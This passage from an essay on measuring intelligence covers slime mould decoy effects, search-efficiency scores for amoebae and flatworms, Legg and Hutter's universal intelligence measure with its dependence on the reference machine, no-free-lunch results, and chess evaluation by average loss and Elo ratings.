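A problem with the score is that adding a bad food can raise it even when the slime mould's behaviour and growth stay the same. In the same example, with two foods on offer, an even split and a random choice both yield 9, so the even split scores 0. With three, a random choice yields only 7. A slime mould that ignored the decoy and kept splitting evenly between the better two would now score (9 − 7) / (10 − 7) = 0.67. The higher score makes some sense, because the slime mould now avoids a bad food that a random chooser would take a third of the time. But most people would hesitate to say that adding the decoy had made the slime mould more intelligent.

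There may also be a good reason for the shift. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal maximising its rate of food gain can violate both kinds of consistency. In the model, foods can disappear and better ones can turn up. The foods available now are a clue to what will be available soon, so a poor option that the animal would never take can be relevant to its choice between two better ones. Inconsistent choices therefore need not be bad, but the model doesn't show that the slime mould's choices are good. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* instead links those choices to a feedback process in the organism, in which flow towards a food encourages more flow. It also notes that some ants are immune to the effect in some situations. Hemingway and colleagues (2021), who tested wild bats, write that researchers have also found decoy effects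 in frogs and fish but know little about what conditions produce them.

### Search efficiency

A score that depends on a random baseline changes with the range of options, as the decoy example shows, and the change can be enormous when there are billions of options. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) proposes a measure for such cases. It defines intelligence as search efficiency, which is how much less effort a system needs to reach its goal than it would by moving at random.

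The first step is to describe the problem space, which has five parts:

- the states the system can be in, including the starting states and the goals
- the operators, or moves from one state to another, each with a cost
- the constraints, which rule out impossible moves
- the evaluation, which says how good each state is
- the horizon, or how many moves ahead the system can take into account

The second step is to work out the average cost of reaching a goal by a random walk, which picks among the permitted moves without favouring any. The third is to find the average cost of the system's own way of getting there. Search efficiency, K, is the logarithm of the ratio:

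K = log₁₀(cost of random walk / cost of system's own search)

K is 3 if the random walk takes 1,000 times as much effort as the system, 0 if both take the same effort, and negative if the system takes more. The logarithm keeps very large ratios manageable and lets the scores for separate stages add up. A system that cuts effort by a factor of 10 in one stage and 100 in an independent second stage cuts it by a factor of 1,000 overall, so its score is 1 + 2 = 3. Optimisation power also uses a random baseline and a logarithm, but it depends on how improbable the outcome is, not on the effort taken to reach it.

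Chis-Ciure and Levin first apply the measure to *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba about 10 micrometres across that crawls towards a chemical signal. Suppose it has to travel 100 micrometres to reach food. They estimate how long a random walk would take by squaring the distance and dividing by the rate at which such cells spread when they wander. Experiments put that rate at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, which gives 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. An amoeba following the signal takes about 100 seconds. The random walk therefore takes 150 to 200 times as long, which puts K between 2.18 and 2.30.

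Their second example is the planarian flatworm *Dugesia japonica*. In barium chloride, about 83% of the worms lose their heads within 72 hours. By day 37 they have grown new heads that tolerate the chemical. Around 2,700 gene transcripts are at higher or lower levels than usual in the new heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that the solution is a particular combination of ten of these 2,700 genes, which gives about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. They imagine 100,000 stem cells each trying one new combination every 30 hours. Trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms take 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

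### A worse rival makes a better worm

The worm's score depends heavily on the assumption that ten genes have to be right, a number no one measured. The following figures change only that number and keep the rest of Chis-Ciure and Levin's calculation.

| Genes in the required combination | Time for random search | K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 × 10²⁷ seconds | 21 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ seconds | 8.6 |
| 3 | 3.5 × 10⁹ seconds | 3.0 |
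| 2 | 3.9 × 10⁶ seconds | 0.1 |

The worm takes 37 days in every row. It is a sextillion times better than chance if it needs to get ten genes right, but hardly better than chance if it needs only two. Chis-Ciure and Levin call their figure conservative because they leave out many genes and later steps that a random search might also have to get right. But they also assume that only one combination works, and that getting nine genes right out of ten doesn't help in finding the tenth. If either assumption is wrong, a random search would be easier and the worm's score would be lower.

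The amoeba's score is much less sensitive. Another common formula for a random walk halves the walk's time and lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00. A random walker that spread ten times more slowly would raise K by 1, again with no change in the amoeba.

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the random baseline, and insist that the random walker must face the same constraints and costs as the organism. They also think it's a virtue that researchers using the measure have to state such choices openly. That is fair, and that openness makes the worm's 21 easy to check and criticise. But there can be more than one random baseline, because choosing at random is only defined once someone has specified the options.

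K has no fixed maximum and tends to be larger when there are more ways to go wrong, so the worm's score of 21 against the amoeba's 2 doesn't show that the worm is better at its task. If a slime mould in the bandit experiment had to start again after every wrong choice, choosing at random would take two attempts on average and choosing perfectly would take one. Even a perfect slime mould would therefore have a K of only log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, though its normalised score would be 1. K is better for measuring how much blind searching a system avoids, and the normalised score is better for measuring how close it comes to the best possible decision.

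### Cognition without neurons

Many biologists who study slime moulds and flatworms work in a research programme called basal cognition, which traces abilities such as memory and decision-making back to organisms without brains. Its critics think it applies these words too broadly. Chis-Ciure and Levin respond to three of these critics.

The philosopher Fred Adams argues that "learning" and "decision" mean less when researchers apply them to cells. He thinks real cognition requires states that represent things, represent them in one way rather than another, and can be wrong. Chis-Ciure and Levin answer with an experiment on planarians. After researchers altered the electrical pattern in a worm's body, it still had one normal head, but when they cut it, the pieces grew into two-headed worms. The pattern seems to encode what the worm will build if injured, not what it looks like now. This answers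 the demand for representation fairly well, but it's less clear that the pattern represents a head in one way rather than another.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects that biologists can't attribute functions such as memory without considering how the parts that perform them evolved. Loy and colleagues reviewed the experiments and found that evidence for associative learning in single-celled organisms, including slime moulds, is limited and that some of it has failed to replicate. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that such experiments are hard to do well and that a high K is not the same as the richer kind of cognition Adams has in mind.

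In *Why can't we say what cognition is*, Facchin doubts that anyone can settle the argument at present. Some philosophers want a "mark of the cognitive", a set of conditions that all cognitive systems meet and nothing else does. Scientists would use it to decide which systems to study, which theories to pursue and which disciplines to include. Facchin argues that a mark meant to capture people's intuitions about cognition won't help with these decisions, since intuitions are a poor guide to scientific categories. If the mark is meant to capture a scientific category, scientists would have to choose between rival traditions, which treat cognition as the manipulation of symbols, the activity of neural networks, or prediction. Each tradition suggests a different mark, and Facchin sees no grounds for choosing between them, because none is obviously false and all have made progress.

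If Facchin is right, a holder of the threshold view can't rule out the slime mould by saying that it lacks cognition. They could still make learning or understanding the threshold, but they would have to defend that choice directly. The utility view is better placed because it doesn't need a mark of the cognitive, but it does need a definition of a decision. Reid defines one as selecting among alternatives on the basis of features that the system can perceive. This definition doesn't specify a mechanism, and a thermostat arguably meets it. Severs and Wang (2025), in *Continual decision-making dynamics across biological organisms*, warn that a definition that is too generous will cover nearly any adaptive response, including reflexes, while one that is too strict will miss real cases. They prefer to reserve "decision" for processes that regulate themselves and depend on the system's history.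 The slime mould would probably qualify and an ordinary thermostat would not, so their definition brings back a threshold, though a low one.

Another response is to stop looking for a boundary and treat cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, including Levin, 2026) takes this view. It places organisms without neurons in a space with three dimensions: how complex their spatial organisation is, how complex their computation is, and how large a role development plays. The space includes slime moulds, bacteria, organoids and living robots made from frog cells. Their positions are only relative, and the paper describes the space as "not metric", so the distance between two organisms has no numerical meaning. The paper therefore gives no score for cognition and doesn't show which organism decides better.

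Solé and colleagues also question how much credit the slime mould deserves. In a well-known experiment from 2000, a slime mould spread through a maze with food at two points, then withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes until a single tube marked the shortest path. Solé and colleagues call this "hybrid cognition", because the experimenters' walls removed most of the possible routes and the slime mould's growth narrowed the rest to the shortest. That is a good reason not to credit the organism with the whole solution. But the same walls would also constrain a random walker, so a score that compares the two measures only what the slime mould adds.

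## Legg and Hutter's measure and the agents it ranks

A slime mould gets a score for choosing between rows of oats and a thermostat gets one for heating a room, but the scores come from different tasks, so they can't show which system is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for all possible agents. They imagined putting an agent into every environment that a computer could simulate and adding up its rewards, with simpler environments counting for more. They called this total the agent's universal intelligence. Nobody could carry out this test, but we can sometimes work out which of two agents would do better in it.

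Unlike the utility view, this measure gives little credit to systems that do well in only one setting. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) argued that intelligence is the ability to deal with a range of possibilities that nobody can fully anticipate, rather than with one fixed and known environment. An intelligent agent may therefore do worse than a specialist at any particular task, especially before it has had time to learn.

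### Building the score

In each cycle of Legg and Hutter's set-up, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. They use rewards because they can't assume that an agent understands instructions, and people train dogs with treats for the same reason. The agent's aim is always to collect as much reward as possible, but each environment rewards different things, so the same set-up can represent a coin game, a maze or a chess match.

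The first term in the measure is V, the total reward an agent can expect in one environment. Over endless cycles this total could be infinite. The usual solution is to discount later rewards, for example by multiplying them by 0.95 for each cycle of delay. But an agent with that discount has no reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and any such limit is too short for some tasks. Legg and Hutter instead include only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

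The second term is E, the set of environments. Legg and Hutter wanted the widest possible set, but some mathematically possible environments have no finite description. They therefore include only computable ones, where a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward from what has happened so far. These environments can still involve chance, since a program can give heads a probability of 1/2 even though it can't predict the toss of a fair coin. They argue that, as far as anyone knows, the physical universe is computable in this sense.

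Because E is infinite, its members can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, so that agents do better on average if they follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they implicitly test whether people prefer the simpler pattern.

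Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times, while a trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity because there is no pattern for a shorter program to use. The length of a program depends on the computer it is written for, so the definition requires choosing a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program.

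The weight of an environment is 2 to the power of −K, so each extra bit halves it. A 3-bit environment has a weight of 1/8 and a 10-bit one has a weight of 1/1,024. Putting the terms together gives:

universal intelligence = sum, over all environments in E, of 2^(−K) × V

### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter rank an agent that acts at random below all others except those that try to do badly. Its score is still above zero, because some environments give high rewards whatever an agent does.

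Legg and Hutter's simplest learner keeps a table of the observations it has seen, the actions it took and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It scores higher than the random agent because many environments have some structure that such a table can capture.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue ranks below this table-learner. It would earn a very high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a tiny weight. If the shortest program for it took 500 bits (an invented figure), even perfect play would add only 2^(−500), or about 3 × 10^(−151), to the total. In other environments, Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns, such as one action always giving more reward than another. The table-learner would be hopeless at chess, but this would barely lower its total.

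A third agent has a longer memory. To show why this helps, Legg and Hutter describe an environment with two actions, "up" and "down", that rewards the agent whenever it switches from its last action, so the best strategy is to alternate. The table-learner can't discover this, because its table records how well each action has been rewarded but not which action came before. It could even do worse than the random agent, because it tends to repeat a rewarded action, and repeating is never rewarded. The agent with the longer memory bases its table on the last two actions, observations and rewards, so it can learn to alternate.

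Legg and Hutter conclude that this agent scores higher in general, because it can adapt to any pattern that the simpler one can. Their argument leaves out the time it takes to learn, and a bigger table takes longer to fill. To keep the total finite, the reward for alternating shrinks by half each cycle, so an agent that needs ten cycles to find the pattern has only about a thousandth of the reward left to gain. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, makes a more general version of this criticism, noting that lucky early choices in simple environments may count for more than good choices in very difficult ones.

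The fourth agent also looks ahead, by adding up the next two rewards. This helps in a playground where an agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb up for nothing and then slide down for sixteen times the reward for resting in that cycle. Rewards again halve with each cycle, but climbing and then sliding still earns about five times as much as resting for two cycles. The fourth agent therefore climbs, while agents that consider only the next reward mostly stay at the bottom.

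AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by how simple it is and how well it fits what has happened so far, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. AIXI's top rank is unsurprising, since Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations.

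Legg and Hutter suggest that a person's universal intelligence may not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, though they say it's difficult to know without experiments. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, and that specialisation would be little help with abstract streams of symbols.

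### Graded without being comparative

The measure treats intelligence as a matter of degree, but as Legg and Hutter intended, an agent's score is "independent of the performance of other possible agents".

Without a baseline, the total includes rewards that don't depend on the agent's decisions, so a total of 0.3 could be excellent or no better than chance. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no agent can score exactly 0 or 1, because some computable environments always give the maximum reward and others never give any, whatever the agent does.

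The normalised score would solve this. It uses the random agent as the baseline and AIXI's total as the best attainable, leaves the ranking unchanged, and still doesn't depend on which agents exist.

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) note in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that Legg and Hutter's definition still works as a measure of intelligence when the set of environments is restricted. If chess were the only environment, Deep Blue would rank near the top and the table-learner near the bottom. On the utility view, this ranking and the one over the wider set can both be right, each for its own context. Legg and Hutter need a reason to prefer the widest context, and a way of weighting its environments that doesn't decide the ranking in advance.

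### Three environments on two machines

Suppose there are only three environments. A generalist earns 0.6 in each of the first two and nothing in the third, while a specialist earns nothing in the first two and 1 in the third. On one reference machine, the shortest programs for these environments are 2, 3 and 10 bits long. On another, they are 5, 6 and 1 bits long.

| Environment | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine |
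|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 1/1,024 | 1/2 |
| **Generalist's total** | | | **0.225** | **0.028** |
| **Specialist's total** | | | **0.001** | **0.5** |

The generalist scores about 230 times as much as the specialist on the first machine, but the specialist scores about 18 times as much on the second, even though neither agent's behavior has changed.

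Legg and Hutter defend Kolmogorov complexity partly on the grounds that it hardly depends on the reference machine. Any reference machine can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator. That addition makes little difference to the complexity of a long string, but it can greatly change a weighted sum. Here no complexity changes by more than nine bits, yet a change of that size can multiply or divide a weight by up to 512, which is easily enough to reverse the ranking.

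Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the machine could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Hibbard proved that the effect can be large. For any environment, one can build a machine that runs it when given the one-bit program "1" and requires every other program to start with a long row of zeros. That environment then has a weight of 1/2, and with enough zeros, the total weight of all the others is as small as one likes. An agent's universal intelligence is then almost exactly half its reward in that environment, so if the environment is chess, the measure is in effect a chess test.

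Leike and Hutter showed that even AIXI is vulnerable to a bad choice of reference machine. AIXI also uses such a machine, to decide how likely each environment is before it has any evidence. Suppose the machine gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Departing then seems too risky, so AIXI will stick to the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. If the real environment has no such penalty, AIXI never learns this, because it would have to depart from the policy to find out.

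The policy can be bad. If it predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will get an average reward of 1/3 by following it, while random guessing would get 1/2. On an ordinary reference machine, an AIXI with a bad enough policy scores close to the minimum. Conversely, for any policy that a computer could follow, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that policy scores close to the maximum.

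Another of their examples nearly turns the measure, which allows any number of degrees, into a pass-or-fail test. They give a weight of 0.999 to an environment where the first action determines whether the agent receives the maximum reward forever or none, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001.

Legg and Hutter listed objectivity among their measure's virtues. Eight years later, Hutter and Leike called the measure "entirely subjective" and described AIXI as a relative theory that depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

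### Natural machines and likely worlds

No one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so it is hard to exclude these strange ones on the grounds that nobody would choose them. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the calculation never converges. Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine. This requires choosing the standard machine first, and the limit on length would have to be strict, because some of the bad machines need only about ten extra bits to run anything written for a good one.

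Legg and Veness (2011) argue in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that very powerful agents such as AIXI will do well on any machine if they can practise on sample environments first. Practice would help an agent that merely starts with the wrong expectations. The argument is less convincing for an AIXI that expects departing from its policy to go badly, because practice doesn't teach an agent about actions it never tries.

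They also suggest a more promising approach, which is to use a reference machine that resembles the real world, so that the weight of each environment would reflect how likely an agent is to face it. Hibbard similarly proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language that works with numbers, as physics does, and setting a minimum and maximum length for the programs so that no single environment dominates.

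Weighting contexts by how often they come up suits the utility view better than it suits Legg and Hutter's measure. An agent's total is then its expected utility over the contexts it is likely to meet. But a deep-sea fish and a stock trader are likely to meet different contexts, so they need different weights, and the scale is no longer universal.

Whether simpler environments should get more weight is disputed. Hibbard points out that Occam's razor favours short *answers*, while the programs in this measure are the *questions*, and longer programs are arguably harder questions. Legg and Hutter had anticipated part of this objection, noting that a complex environment may be easy and that they wanted to reward agents for expecting simplicity, not for coping with difficulty. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance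 in decision-making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies a deeper assumption, that environments are similar enough to compare and combine into one number. Legg and Hutter compare and combine them by capping the total reward in each one at 1. A reward of 0.5 means the same in chess as on the slide only because they defined it that way.

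### No free lunch

Even if the set of environments were finite, weighting them equally might not separate better agents from worse ones. In 1997 William Macready and David Wolpert, who later defined an action's intelligence as the fraction of alternatives it beats, proved one of the "no free lunch" theorems: all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems.

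A small coin game shows how this happens. Two players guess the results of two tosses, and both start by guessing heads. For the second toss, the "repeat" player guesses whatever came up on the first, and the "switch" player guesses the opposite. The last column uses invented weights that are higher for sequences with a simple pattern.

| Sequence | Correct guesses, "repeat" | Correct guesses, "switch" | Equal weight | Weight favouring simplicity |
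|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Heads, tails | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Tails, heads | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Tails, tails | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

With equal weights, both players average one correct guess. Any other rule would average the same, because for every sequence in which a guess is right, there is another, identical up to that point, in which it is wrong. With the weights that favour simplicity, "repeat" averages 1.3 and "switch" averages 0.7.

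Hibbard proved a similar result for agents that interact with their environments. He considered environments that have a finite number of states and never return to the same state, and gave equal weight to all environments of the same size. Every agent then gets the same score. The condition that states never repeat has some basis in physics, since the second law of thermodynamics implies that the universe never exactly repeats itself. People can still learn from experience because similar situations tend to have similar results, but Hibbard's weighting doesn't favor environments where this is true.

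The social scientist Bruce Edmonds argued that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply, because they don't weight environments equally. They are right, but if every agent ties under equal weights, any difference between their scores must come from the choice of weights as well as from the agents. For the utility view, this is a strong argument that intelligence depends on context, since learning from the past is a good way to decide only in a world where the past is some guide to the future.

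### Turning the measure into a test

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate the score. Finding the shortest program for an environment means ruling out all the shorter ones, and no general method exists for telling whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Hutter thought this was acceptable in a definition, and that researchers should look for better tests rather than change the definition. Mathematicians similarly define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind, although they can only test for some patterns.

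The C-test, which José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998, is an earlier, related test in which people or machines continue sequences of letters. An easy question is "a, d, g, j", where the answer is m. A harder one is "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", which alternates between two sequences and continues with g. The test uses a computable measure of complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length. Every question has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, so the choice of reference machine matters less. Legg and Hutter mainly criticized the test because the test-taker only has to predict, not act.

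Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed an interactive test that can stop at any moment and still give an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test adapts to the test-taker's ability and is meant for animals and machines of any speed. Its environments must react immediately, distinguish between agents and have balanced expected scores. Complex environments count for more than they do in Legg and Hutter's definition. According to a forum post, *AIXI-style IQ tests*, the test starts with simple environments and moves on to harder ones, leaving out those that behave randomly or where the agent can die. It also has rules against deliberately failing hard tasks to get easy ones.

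Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, uses environments written in BF, a programming language with eight symbols. They generate programs at random, so each extra bit halves a program's chance of appearing, and no weights need to be added afterwards. They discard programs that run for too long. One bit of each program determines whether its rewards are reversed, so the random agent averages exactly zero, which provides a baseline that the original measure lacked.

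They ran several learning agents, most of them in 10,000 sampled environments. With 100,000 cycles in each environment, the ranking from lowest to highest was:

1. Random, which scored 0.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward for each action and ignores observations.
3. Q(0), a standard learning algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action.
4. Q(λ), a more general version of the same algorithm.
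5. HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI.

Legg and Veness expected this order. With fewer cycles, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly. When they varied MC-AIXI's settings, more planning consistently raised its score, but more memory seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point. Longer memory therefore helps less reliably than the "up and down" example suggests, at least in runs of 50,000 cycles.

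The ranking held under small changes to the reference machine, such as the number of symbols it used. Legg and Veness were somewhat reassured that BF was the first and only machine they tried. That is decent evidence that an ordinary machine can give sensible results, but variations on one machine can't show how much the ranking would change on a very different one. *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) repeated the tests and got similar results for the four simpler learning agents but not for MC-AIXI, the top-ranked agent.

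Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues provide some evidence on the question Legg and Hutter left open. They gave people and a simple Q-learning program the same interactive tasks, in small environments with three, six or nine states, and the people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspected this was because the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. If so, the result supports the guess that human intelligence is specialised, but gives little idea of how people would do in a wider range of environments.

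*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) calls Legg and Hutter's measure practically uncomputable and replaces it with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks, which is easy to calculate once someone has chosen the tasks and weights. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) descends from the C-test and uses large language models as its reference. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) keeps the original measure as a theoretical guide, with AIXI as the endpoint of a continuum of intelligence. The paper says that because the scale is continuous, there is no need to define the exact score at which a system reaches human-level or superhuman intelligence.

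## The chess computer

Deep Blue has very little universal intelligence, yet in 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Chess is the clearest case for applying the utility view, because everyone agrees on the goal and a computer can assign a value to each decision separately.

### The price of a move

Chess programs, or engines, usually value a position in pawns. A value of +1.0 means a player's advantage is worth about one extra pawn. The engine makes a rough estimate from features such as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the kings. It then improves this estimate by looking ahead, assuming each side will play its best move.

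Suppose a player is choosing between two moves, and the opponent has two possible replies to each. The values are invented and show how good each position is for the player.

| Move | Value after one reply | Value after the other | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a pawn | +1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Castle | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Taking the pawn works only if the opponent blunders, so the engine values it at −0.5. Castling is worth +0.2. A player who takes the pawn therefore loses 0.7 pawns of value. The average of these losses over many moves is a measure of how well someone plays.

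The best possible loss is zero, so the normalised score is 1 minus the ratio of the player's average loss to a random player's. If random moves lose 3 pawns on average (another invented figure), an amateur who loses 0.5 per move scores 0.83 and a champion who loses 0.1 scores 0.97. The amateur loses five times as much per move as the champion, but their scores are close because both lose far less than a random player.

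An evaluation in pawns is only a proxy for what players want, which is to win. With perfect play on both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so most moves that lower the evaluation slightly don't change the result. A move rated 0.2 pawns below the engine's first choice may even be better against a fallible opponent. Suppose a safe move always draws, which scores half a point, and a trap wins half the time and otherwise draws. The trap scores 0.75 points on average, but the engine rates it lower because its evaluation is based on the opponent's best reply.

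The average can also hide whether a player's losses were gradual or sudden. Someone who gives away 0.1 pawns on each of 40 moves has the same average as someone who plays 39 perfect moves and then loses 4 pawns on one move. The first player may well survive if the opponent is equally careless, but the second has probably lost.

### Ranking champions who never met

In *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* (2006), Guid and Bratko used average loss to compare world champions from different eras. They had the engine Crafty evaluate the moves from the champions' title matches. José Raúl Capablanca, the third world champion, had the lowest average loss, according to ChessBase's *Computers choose*.

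Capablanca's positions were also comparatively simple, which gave him fewer chances to go wrong. Guid and Bratko therefore estimated how well the champions would have played if they had all faced equally complex positions. Vladimir Kramnik, the champion at the time, came first on that criterion. Both comparisons used the same moves, so the change in first place came from the choice of context.

In *Computer analysis of world champions*, the mathematician Søren Riis questioned whether anyone could identify the best player of all time with a version of Crafty that always looked only 12 plies ahead, a ply being one move by one player. This is a serious problem because a champion who saw something on the fifteenth ply might be marked down for a brilliant move. Guid and Bratko, in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, described the aim of the comparison more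 modestly, as assessing one aspect of playing strength.

Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth modelled how players choose moves. Their model gives every legal move a probability, with lower probabilities for moves the engine scores as worse. Two numbers describe each group of players: how sensitive they are to small differences in value, and how consistently they avoid large mistakes. Regan and Haworth left out the first eight turns, which players often know by heart, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. The fitted numbers changed smoothly with players' official ratings. They also found little or no inflation in those ratings over the decades, so a given rating continued to mean roughly the same quality of play.

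Spectators have since begun to discuss average loss too. When Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi drew the third game of their 2021 title match, their accuracy amazed people watching online. In *Exact, Exacting*, cynosureChess confirmed that the players' average losses were low even by the standards of top grandmasters.

### A scale with no zero

The official ratings work quite differently. The Elo system, named after its inventor Arpad Elo, ignores the moves and uses only the results. It predicts a player's score, with a draw counting as half a point, from the difference between two ratings:

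predicted score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent has a predicted score of 0.76, and a player rated 400 points above has a predicted score of 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes by the difference between the actual and predicted scores, multiplied by a constant that is often 16 or 32. With a constant of 32, a player who leads by 200 points gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a loss.

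Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change none of them. A club of beginners and a club of grandmasters could have the same average rating if they never played each other. Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, a record at the time, and engines now have ratings well over 3000. An engine rated 3282 should average 0.91 points per game against Carlsen at his peak, but this prediction holds only if people and engines have played enough games against each other to put their ratings on the same scale.

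Elo ratings compare ways of deciding, as the utility view requires, without a random baseline or an engine's evaluations. But a rating depends on who else is playing, which is the weakness Legg and Hutter saw in ranking machines against a population.

### When the ranking goes in a circle

Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. If they all play each other equally often, each wins half its games, so Elo gives them equal ratings. It then predicts a score of 0.5 for every game, even though every result is certain.

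Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, also point out that a player's rating goes up if someone adds copies of an opponent it beats. Suppose a second rock joins rock, paper and scissors. If all four players meet equally often and the rocks draw with each other, paper's rating settles about 92 points above that of the rocks, and scissors' rating settles about 92 points below it. Elo then predicts that paper will score 0.74 against scissors, even though paper always loses to scissors.

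Balduzzi and colleagues found a milder cycle among three real programs that play the board game Go. The programs were Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a "value network", which estimates who is winning, and the other a "policy network", which suggests moves.

| Pairing | First program's actual score | Elo's prediction | Prediction of extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
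| Policy version against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen against value version | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The extended version, which gives each program two more numbers to describe cycles, predicts the right one in all three.

These cycles make it hard to rank all players by intelligence. They are less of a problem for the utility view, which treats the opponent as part of the context. Zen decides better than the policy version against the value version, but worse when the two play each other. To say which program is better overall, one has to specify how often each opponent will turn up. Average loss per move gives each player a single number, which rules out cycles in the ranking but also means it can't predict the cycles that occur in play.

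### How much of the ranking survives

*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes the extreme case of this problem, a purely cyclic game, in which players have no meaningful levels of skill. It adds that real games tend to have both cycles and some genuine ranking.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, studied the mixture of consistent rankings and cycles (A beats B, B beats C, but C beats A) in nine games. For most of the games, they built about 1,000 programs that differed in how thoroughly they searched, including some that tried to lose. Cycles were most common among programs of middling strength and became rarer towards the strongest and weakest. A plot of the amount of cycling, with strength on the vertical axis, is shaped like a spinning top.

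They also proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, each player uses its early moves to spell out a code number with stones on its own half of the board, which has room for about 2^1000 such numbers. The players then look up which of them is supposed to win, and play accordingly. Whoever writes the lookup table can choose any pattern of results, including one giant cycle. Nobody would play Go like this, so the cycle shows how strange the full set of possible strategies is but is almost no help in ranking good players.

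Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human chess, using over a billion online games. They grouped players into bands by rating and counted cycles of three bands. Most cycles occurred at ratings between 1300 and 1700, as did most players. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that this is why so many people get stuck at those ratings, since they have to learn to counter many different styles. That is plausible, but each band is an average over many players, so the cycles are weak evidence about individuals. Bands with similar ratings also score close to even against each other, so chance could account for some of the cycles. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in Chinese chess.

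Among strong chess players, results fit a ranking well. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, analysed 4.7 million online games between such players. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Results in the video game StarCraft II were less orderly, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times.

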